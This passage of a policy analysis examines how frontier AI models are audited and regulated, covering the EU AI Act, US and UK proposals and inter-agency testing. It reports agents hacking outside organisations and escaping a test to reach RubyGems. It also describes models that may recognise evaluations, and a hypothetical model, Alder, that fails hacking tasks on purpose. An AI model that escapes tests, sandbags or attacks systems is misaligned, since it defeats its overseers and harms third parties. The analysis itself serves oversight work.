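Cotra doubts that anyone can properly audit claims about loss of control yet. She argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions, as scientists do, than certify answers. She seems right about deception and about most of what METR reviews. Her argument applies less to the checks in the list above, because an auditor can confirm from a log whether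 a test took place. Illinois could reasonably start with those checks, as long as nobody describes a clean audit as proof that a model is safe.

### When the client chooses the auditor

A company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting for it. The firm approved accounts that concealed enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to register and inspect the auditors of public companies, and banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

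Anthropic has also engaged Accenture as an evaluator, but those rules might not allow this because Accenture has a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to its corporate clients. Accenture is far too large to depend on one customer, so it may meet Anthropic's standard on financial dependence, but it still has a commercial reason to want Claude to be popular.

METR does not have that problem, but its critics point to others. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated an employee of the audited firm would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

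Gyges is right about authority. The record on independence is more mixed, because METR has publicly told Anthropic several times that the company's evidence was inadequate, criticism that friends might have softened. But an evaluator can criticize a report bluntly and still share its writers' assumptions about which risks matter and how much risk is tolerable, and readers would have trouble noticing those shared assumptions. A wider range of evaluators would help, including some who know nobody at the companies.

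Few independent auditors are available. Stein and colleagues estimate that drawing out the evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. Covering the four cross-sector capabilities would therefore take up to 48 people for one developer and 288 for the six companies that have pledged to the White House to hire outside auditors. Some auditors could work on more than one company, so the true number would be lower. Anthropic, by comparison, has six auditors from METR. People who can do this work can usually earn more by building models, and AISI wants to hire them too.

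### Accreditation, pooled money and guaranteed access

Accreditation means that a public body checks auditors' skills and conflicts of interest before they may work. Stein and colleagues recommend it, along with penalties for poor work, and Thurnherr and colleagues also support it. It would stop a developer from hiring a friendly consultancy with no relevant experience. But if it came with a detailed list of approved tests, it could keep today's weak methods in use, and the few organisations that already know the field might be the only ones to qualify. A regulator could start with rules on conflicts of interest and publication, then add technical requirements, first for hacking tests and later for deception tests.

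Under pooled funding, developers would not choose their auditors or pay them directly. They would pay a levy into a common fund, and a public body would assign the auditors and pay them from it. Good evidence for pooled funding comes from Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated a sample of the measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

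The experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of the money alone is unknown. The repeated measurements were probably important, but they are harder to arrange for AI. An inspector can measure the same chimney again the next day, but a second deception test may give a different result because the model recognises the test or because the second team is better at elicitation. Random assignment would also waste scarce skills if it sent a biology specialist to judge a cyber range. A public body could keep a short list of qualified evaluators for each capability and choose from it at random.

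Neither remedy helps much if the evaluator lacks access, as happened to AISI with Mythos 5.1. Stein and colleagues argue that auditors need guaranteed access to the model, the security systems and the premises, with security clearances for the most sensitive work. A developer can promise all of this in a contract, as Anthropic largely has, but a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and companies with more to hide are less likely to sign.

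## Giving one body legal power to test models and act on the results

A law can bind companies that would never sign such a contract. The European Union's AI Act goes further than any American or British law because it gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, power over general-purpose models regardless of which industries use them. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since August 2026, but so far it has mostly asked questions.

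### From a training run to a recall

The Act's strictest rules cover models that pose "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. A model is presumed to belong in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The European Commission can change that threshold. It can also add other models to the group because of their test results, number of users or access to tools, according to a Commission question-and-answer page. The amount of computation used in training is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it before there is a finished model to test.

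The developer must tell the Commission about such a model, evaluate it (partly by attacking it as a misuser would), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. For models already on the market by August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explains, but few of today's frontier models are that old.

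A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can warn the AI Office about a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel to vote for this warning, called a "qualified alert", which means at least 31 members if all the seats are full. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act or close the alert. Two weeks is fast, but getting 31 members to agree may take longer because most of them have university jobs.

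The European Commission usually starts with informal talks, called technical compliance dialogues, which it describes as its "first tool of choice". If they fail, it can demand documents. It can test a model itself if the documents don't show whether the developer has complied, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. Before testing, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

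The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for these tests and gives the tester broad powers. The Commission can ask for the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It sets the deadline and can make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. By contrast, AISI and METR get only the access a developer chooses to give.

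The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. In judging their independence, it considers shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contract with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but it may count against some of the people who know frontier models best, because they gained that knowledge through paid work for developers.

After a bad result, the Commission can require the developer to comply with the Act, add safeguards, restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission then makes legally binding, an option that Christoph (2026) compares to competition law in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* In an urgent case, if the Commission has initial evidence of a breach, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

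The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that refuses to provide documents or access faces the same maximum. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. Under Article 101 of the Act, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

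The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, also put the AI Office in charge of many products that a developer builds on its own model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions for banks and for products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A sector regulator would therefore still be mainly responsible for a European version of the loan assistant or the symptom adviser, while the AI Office would be responsible for the model underneath.

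### Where the four capabilities fit

The Code of Practice names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the same four and adds threats to fundamental rights. Only one of the four cross-sector capabilities is listed by name.

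| Capability | A named systemic risk? | Where the Code covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence uplift | Yes, as cyber offence | A risk in its own right |
| Autonomous replication | No | A possible cause of loss of control |
| Deception | No | A possible cause of loss of control; also a means of harmful manipulation |
| Situational awareness | No | A possible cause of loss of control |

This coverage is better than that of any of the three developers' voluntary frameworks. To assess loss of control properly, a developer that follows the Code must consider whether its model can copy itself or deceive its testers. However, the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, and it is up to the Commission to find fault with that decision afterwards.

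Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act, and Christoph notes that they can expect more requests for information.

### A small office with large powers

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in a parliamentary answer that the safety unit had more than 40. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security.

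The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the whole Office, but funding for them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety unit, it would have 76 people, fewer than AISI and short of the 100 the Code's drafters wanted. AISI only has to test models, whereas the Office also has to read companies' paperwork, negotiate with them and defend its decisions in court.

The Office buys in some of the skills it lacks. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, with separate contracts for risks including loss of control and cyber offence. This helps, but AISI spends several times as much every year. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise it on testing.

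The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. The requests went to more than 30 companies, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) calls them a preliminary step before any formal investigation. They covered security, outside testing and how developers monitor their models after release. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents developers, describes the office's approach before the requests as very cooperative.

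The Commission's tone hardened on 11 September, when a spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

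The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. In November, the Commission questioned both companies again, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the requests.

There is no public sign of a compulsory test, an order or a fine. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, supported by researchers and members of the European Parliament, were still urging the EU in November to go beyond requests for information. A slow start is not unusual. The Commission opened cases against large platforms within months of gaining powers under another law, the Digital Services Act, but fined none of them in the first year. But frontier models change much faster than social networks,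 so a case that takes a year may end with a ruling on a model no longer in use.

### Models that are not yet for sale

The Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Many of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during that kind of work.

The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that a developer's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Lawyers cited by Constantin think the exemption puts testing out of reach. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts a product on the market.

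The Commission's reading seems stronger when the company later sells the model, because a developer can hardly manage a model's risks from the start of training if nobody may ask what happened during training. It seems weaker for a model that never leaves the laboratory. The Hugging Face break-in was a mixed case. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the agent combined OpenAI's GPT with a model the company had not yet released.

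Even if the courts agree with the Commission, its most severe orders concern the European market, so a recall would not stop OpenAI from running a model in its own San Francisco offices. An order to add safeguards might do more. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problem.

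The Commission also depends on companies to report incidents. It has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. At the time, the Commission did not yet have the power to punish OpenAI for not reporting it.

### What Washington and London have proposed

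No American law gives a federal body comparable powers, and Executive Order 14409 made testing voluntary. Members of Congress have proposed several alternatives.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published an AI safety framework in October 2026. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set standards for frontier models, including standards on loss of control. Government and outside testers would examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards. A committee aide suggested that people with national security expertise should test whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons, and that outside groups might test whether agents deceive their operators or escape.

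That division of labour makes sense, but the framework has only six points and leaves enforcement undecided. The aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties. NIST has little experience of imposing penalties and CAISI's budget is small, so Congress would have to provide both funding and an enforcer. Cantwell had earlier co-sponsored a narrower bill that would establish CAISI in law, making it harder for a president to redirect. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so she may soon chair the committee. A bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

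The draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, relies more on developers. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that each company would have to publish a safety framework with the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The framework would also have to cover internal use, including cases where a model gets around human oversight. A company that broke the safety rules could owe up to $1 million a day.

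For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate model development. Trahan's office said the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal rules that state attorneys general could still enforce. Critics replied that Congress would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.

A third bill, from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers to build a "kill switch" for their most powerful models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Ignoring the order would cost a company up to $20 million a day, and lacking a working switch would cost it up to $2 million a day. CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

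The power to order a shutdown would be valuable in a crisis, but only once somebody had noticed the crisis. It would have been useless during the three days before AISI's staff noticed what their test agents were doing. An order would also come too late if the model had already copied itself to a server its developer did not control.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent evaluation, and freedom for states to go further. None of the three congressional proposals clearly delivers all of this.

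In Britain, the debate is about giving AISI a basis in law. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would legislate to make developers' testing promises binding and to turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. No such law has followed. Binding promises would give AISI a right to the models it now has to ask for, and arm's-length status would give it some protection from ministers. Neither change would let it stop a release, a power the Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator to have.

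| | Who tests | Who decides | What they can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, then the Commission or its experts | The Commission | Documents, access, safeguards, withdrawal, recall, fines |
| Cantwell framework | Government and outside groups | Undecided; NIST sets the standards | Undecided |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Mainly the developer | The developer sets thresholds; states help enforce | Fines of up to $1 million a day |
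| Lieu–Moran bill | Its subject is emergencies, not testing | Homeland Security | Shutdown or limits, with daily fines |
| Kyle's 2024 plan | AISI | Ministers had not settled this | Access to models |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | AISI's expertise, alongside a regulator | A dedicated regulator | Access and conditions on release |

### Should the tester also be the enforcer?

The main argument for giving one body both jobs is that it could require developers to act on its findings. After GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks, such a body could have made OpenAI fix the problem and then repeated the tests. Its staff would already know the logs, so they could judge whether a proposed fix dealt with the cause, while a separate enforcer would have to learn what happened from a report.

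Volkswagen's diesel cars show how much a tester can gain from legal power. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published measurements of the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads and found far more pollution than the limits in the laboratory tests allowed. The cars' software detected the official test and turned the pollution controls up only during it, much as a model might behave well because it detects an evaluation. The researchers could do little except publish. California's air regulator and the EPA had their own laboratories and could refuse to approve new cars. They repeated the measurements, rejected the company's explanations and withheld approval for its 2016 diesels. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

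But the regulators had approved these cars for years, using a standard test that the company knew in advance, before a small university team caught the problem. Having the power both to test the cars and to act on the results helped the regulators extract a confession, but it did not ensure that anyone ran a test that would reveal the problem.

The main argument against giving one body both powers is that people tell an enforcer less. In December 1974 an airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that another airline's crew had nearly hit the same mountain a few weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached the pilots who died. The FAA set up a scheme for reporting such mistakes, but pilots distrusted it because the agency could punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes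 names before sharing reports, and has received more than two million of them.

Developers might react as the pilots did. Anthropic let AISI researchers read unredacted transcripts of its model's attack on a real software project, but its lawyers would probably have been more reluctant if AISI could have fined the company 3% of its turnover. Voluntary disclosure also has limits, since the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office did not answer its questions.

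Candour also matters more for some kinds of evidence than others. The FAA could not have learned of a pilot's near miss unless the pilot reported it. A tester with the weights and enough computing power can measure a model's hacking skill even if the developer is unhelpful, so a legal right of access is enough for most of that work. But to investigate deception or internal accidents, an outsider needs engineers to explain how they trained the model, which odd results they have seen and where the logs are misleading. A law can make a developer hand over documents much more easily than it can make engineers give this kind of help.

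The other danger is pressure on the results. If a score can trigger a recall, the company will fight the score, and its government may join in. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price". Testers inside the Commission would know that a harsh finding about an American model could start a trade dispute, so they might soften it or wait for more proof than safety requires. AISI's finding that Astra still attacked in a few runs after clearer instructions was worth publishing as a warning, but a company's lawyers would have many ways to challenge it in court.

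Court scrutiny could also improve the tests, because a tester who expects to defend a result before judges will keep better records and repeat more runs. Testers without legal powers face pressure too. The White House told CAISI to stop publishing, although CAISI could not block models.

An enforcer that runs its own tests may also be slow to admit that it cleared a dangerous model. Congress recognised a similar problem in 1974, when it took the National Transportation Safety Board out of the Transportation Department, which also contained the FAA. The board investigates crashes and can criticise the FAA's decisions, but it cannot make rules. The agencies and companies that receive its recommendations adopt most of them, although this can take years.

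The EU has partly separated the roles. Outside experts can run the tests, and the scientific panel can raise an alert without the Commission's permission. But the Commission chooses the experts, and the panel's rules do not require the Office to publish its reasons when it closes an alert, so the Office could drop an inconvenient warning without public scrutiny.

A modest change would keep most of the advantages of both arrangements. The testers would finish and sign their report before anyone discussed penalties. The officials with legal powers would then have to answer it in writing by a fixed date, publishing as much as security allows. The AI Office could do this with two teams. Britain could do it with AISI and a new regulator, if AISI had its own legal right to access the models.

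The handover would take time, which is a serious problem when a release is a week away, so the enforcer would need the power to hold the release while it read the report. The Commission's interim orders come close to this power, but the Commission must first find evidence that the developer has broken the law, and a model can be dangerous before anyone has found a breach.

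## How institutions make up for what each one lacks

The European Commission has more legal power over frontier models than any other body, but it still needs outside expertise. Its AI Office hires contractors, and in 2025 it ran cyber tests with the British and Australian institutes. CAISI also relies on experts from other agencies, and Anthropic has obtained help with work involving nuclear secrets from the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons.

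### Borrowing experts and clearances

CAISI is too small to employ its own specialists in virology, nuclear weapons and hacking. In November 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it set up a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members: the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. CAISI chairs the group, which by May 2026 included people from more than 10 agencies. Its members develop tests together, assess national security risks and red-team models.

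CAISI contributes its agreements with developers, which waive the usual terms of service so that testers can attack a model's safeguards without breaking a contract. The agreements it signed in May 2026 also allow testing in classified environments and let evaluators from other agencies take part through TRAINS (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). A government virologist could therefore test an unreleased Google model without their agency having to negotiate with Google.

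Little of the TRAINS group's output is public. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed three goals for the group, which included passing findings to national security agencies but not publishing them. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many of CAISI's evaluations drew on the group, or whether any agency improved its defences as a result.

TRAINS also has gaps in areas that none of its members covers. Its announced list of subjects is open-ended and includes nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyber security, critical infrastructure and conventional weapons. But it doesn't mention deception or self-copying, which no founding agency specialises in.

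A company can use secret knowledge without receiving all of it. In April 2024, for example, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of signs that a conversation is about building a weapon rather than a subject like nuclear medicine, and kept its classification low enough for Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that checks conversations with Claude.

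The NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so neither could show the other its best evidence for checking the classifier. Anthropic therefore generated artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, with 96.2% of its labels correct overall.

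These figures are less reassuring than they look, because the test included few harmless prompts. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so the same errors make up 3.8% of all labels and 5.2% of the labels on harmful prompts. About 73% of the prompts were therefore harmful, and only 80 or so were harmless. With no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts, the true false alarm rate could still be almost 4%, at 95% confidence.

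Nearly all real conversations about nuclear matters are harmless. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 were harmful and the false alarm rate was 1%. The classifier would catch about 19 of the 20 and also flag about 1,000 innocent conversations. Anthropic did get false alarms when news from the Middle East led more people to ask about nuclear weapons. It responded by adding a step that reviews several flagged conversations together.

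The classifier screens for people seeking help with a weapon, but it does not measure how much help Claude could give them. Anthropic's account does not include the NNSA's conclusions on that. The company offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but they can decline. Anyone who runs a downloadable model can also leave the classifier out.

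### Sharing the work between countries

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 that their AI safety institutes would test models together. The institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and one of OpenAI's o1 in December, covering biology, hacking and software development. Each institute ran its own tests, so some work was still duplicated.

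Developers still deal with both institutes. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced agreements with CAISI and AISI on the same day in May. But neither institute can promise the other a model that belongs to a company, as the 2026 dispute over British access showed.

A larger group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), works on testing methods. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The United Kingdom coordinates the network, and the other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

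The network has run three joint exercises. The first, in November 2024, was a pilot, and the second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third, published in July 2025, which tested agents. Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. France and Kenya wrote new tasks, and six countries translated the material and checked the results in their own languages. No single institute is likely to have staff who can judge an agent's behaviour in Telugu, Korean and Kiswahili.

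The human checks were necessary. The organisers had two language models grade the agents' behaviour, and the models disagreed with the human graders about 23% and 28% of the time. In most languages the models were more lenient, so an institute that relied on the models alone would have called too many agents safe.

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cyber tests on two open models, using two public benchmarks. They found that doubling an agent's text limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) produced almost no extra successes, but warned that this might not hold for better models. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual limit does change the results, so good practice for testing agents can evidently go out of date within a year.

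The network completed its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in time for a July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guidance covers choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's abilities and keeping usable logs. Common methods make it easier for one country to use another's results. But the network's third exercise hid the models' names and focused on method, so no government could learn from it whether a particular new model was dangerous. The United States, where most of the leading developers are, was not listed as a participant in the exercise.

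### Testing a model without seeing its weights

A tester risks revealing a test by sending its questions to a developer's computers, but if the developer hands over its model's weights instead, it risks losing its most valuable property. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for this problem. OpenMined's main program, PySyft, can run an evaluation inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything it holds in memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it.

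An evaluation of this kind has five main steps:

1. One side starts the enclave. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running.
2. Both sides check the fingerprint against the software they agreed to use.
3. The developer sends in the model, and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted.
4. Each side reviews and approves the code that will use them.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

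Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company not to work together against them.

OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic tried a small version in 2024, using GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of public data as stand-ins for real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, but the computation took only 71 seconds. The rest of the time went to human review and approval, even though everyone was on the same call.

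In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test that involved real secrets. Singapore's institute and AVERI, an American non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the test left some problems unsolved. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary, but it accepted the arrangement anyway. Google's own services also verified the fingerprint, on Google's cloud. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to some extent, though much less than if it had sent its questions in the ordinary way.

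The method suits a list of questions better than a cyber range, where an agent may work for hours across many connected machines. The largest models also need many chips, and nobody has yet shown this kind of test working across a large cluster. A model may still recognise the questions as a test, even though an enclave can keep its developer from training on them.

CAISI's own work with OpenMined is still research. NIST expects it to inform voluntary standards and gives the effect of AI on workers' productivity as an example of something to measure (*CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). Using enclaves to test unreleased models for dangerous capabilities would go well beyond that.

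### Sharing the software

AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024, free for anyone to use, so a new evaluator need not spend months writing all of its own. A tester builds an evaluation from a set of tasks, a method for attempting them (including any tools the model may use) and a way of scoring the answers. Inspect then runs the evaluation and records what the model did. Another team can run the same evaluation on a different company's model with very little extra work.

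CAISI has also published code, including improved software for testing whether an attacker can hijack an agent. AISI contributed HiBayES to the network's third exercise. This statistical tool helps testers estimate how uncertain a result is when they have run many related tasks.

Institutions that share software can also share its mistakes. In its 2024 pilot, the network tested the same model with both Inspect and Moonshot, a Singaporean alternative, and members compared the results and fixed code together. In the third exercise, agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the cyber tasks they failed. They could still have solved those tasks another way, but the faults may have made the agents look less capable than they were.

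Software also does not include secret test questions or secure networks. A small regulator could use Inspect to run a published set of questions on a symptom adviser fairly quickly, but should not use it to test a frontier model on a simulated power grid.

### One model and four institutions

Suppose an American company trains a model called Alder. The company tests it, CAISI repeats a sample of the tests, the NSA adds classified cyber tests, and sector regulators receive the results that concern their industries. Each institution does the part it is best at. All of this would be voluntary for the company.

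The company runs 200 tasks and finds that Alder is good at hacking but below the company's threshold. In six transcripts, Alder seems to fail a hacking task on purpose. The staff discuss these transcripts, decide that the failures are probably ordinary mistakes, and leave them out of the summary they send to CAISI.

CAISI reruns 20 of the 200 tasks. Suppose a software fault had also spoiled the company's results on 10 of them. If CAISI chooses its 20 at random, there is a 34% chance that it picks none of the spoiled tasks and misses the fault. A sample of 60 would reduce that to less than 3% but take three times as much work. Both figures assume random selection, so they don't apply if the company chooses the sample.

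Repeating the tasks may not reproduce the six transcripts, because Alder might behave differently. CAISI therefore needs the original logs, including those from runs the company considered unimportant. The Canadian institute argues in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should provide enough information for others to understand and use their results. CAISI can only request the logs. If they never arrive, the company is responsible, because it has the evidence and decides whether to release the model.

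Now suppose CAISI does get the transcripts and suspects that Alder is hiding some of its hacking skill. CAISI notes this on page 40 of a long technical report, which it sends to the NSA with a table of scores. The NSA team uses only the table. Alder then does badly on the classified benchmark, and the NSA concludes that it is not a covered frontier model.

The NSA's director is responsible for that decision, but it is much less clear who is responsible for dealing with the suspected deception. That may fall to CAISI, which coordinates federal agencies on AI risks, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that this role is not set out in law. Outsiders would struggle to find out what went wrong. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents about the government's testing framework and reached an agreement in September 2026, but the administration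 then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Suppose instead that the NSA reads page 40, tests Alder more carefully and finds that it can break into a type of controller used in electrical substations. The finding is classified. FERC's staff may receive only a warning that Alder has advanced cyber capabilities, which is too general for a power company to know which equipment to check. The NSA could write a version that people without clearances can use, as the NNSA did for Anthropic. That version might name the controller and the fix but not the attack.

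CISA would be responsible for getting that warning to the power companies. FERC could order a stronger security standard, but this would take far longer than Alder's release. If the NSA never writes the shareable version, it would be unreasonable to blame FERC or the power companies, because they do not know they have missed anything.

The hospital and the bank need different information from the same tests. Their regulators do not need to know about substations, but they should know that Alder may deliberately underperform. CAISI would have to send them that finding separately, and no law clearly requires it to. Once they have the finding, the FDA is responsible for asking manufacturers about it, and the banking agencies for asking banks.

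Information also has to get back to the company and CAISI, who most need to know if the bank later finds its loan assistant hiding errors. The bank will probably complain to the company, which can decide whether to tell anyone else or have the model tested again.

Institutions could prevent many of these failures by each naming a person to send and receive reports. The sender would put serious doubts on the first page, and the recipient would have to confirm in writing what they intended to do about them. This would take very little work, and it would have kept the warning on page 40 from being missed.

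### Where cooperation runs out

Institutions can get most of the skills, tools and clearances they lack by cooperating. A virologist can advise CAISI without leaving the National Institutes of Health, and any number of evaluators can use Inspect at once. These arrangements require money and staff time but no new law.

Legal authority is much harder to share. Agencies can sometimes help each other use powers they already have, but cooperation does not give them new ones. If CAISI cannot delay Alder's release, working with METR and AISI does not change that, because they cannot delay it either. The forum of British regulators has the same limitation.

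Voluntary cooperation also cannot guarantee access. Even in OpenMined's system, which protects both sides' secrets very well, whoever hosts the enclave can turn it off, and the test cannot begin unless the developer agrees to send in the model.
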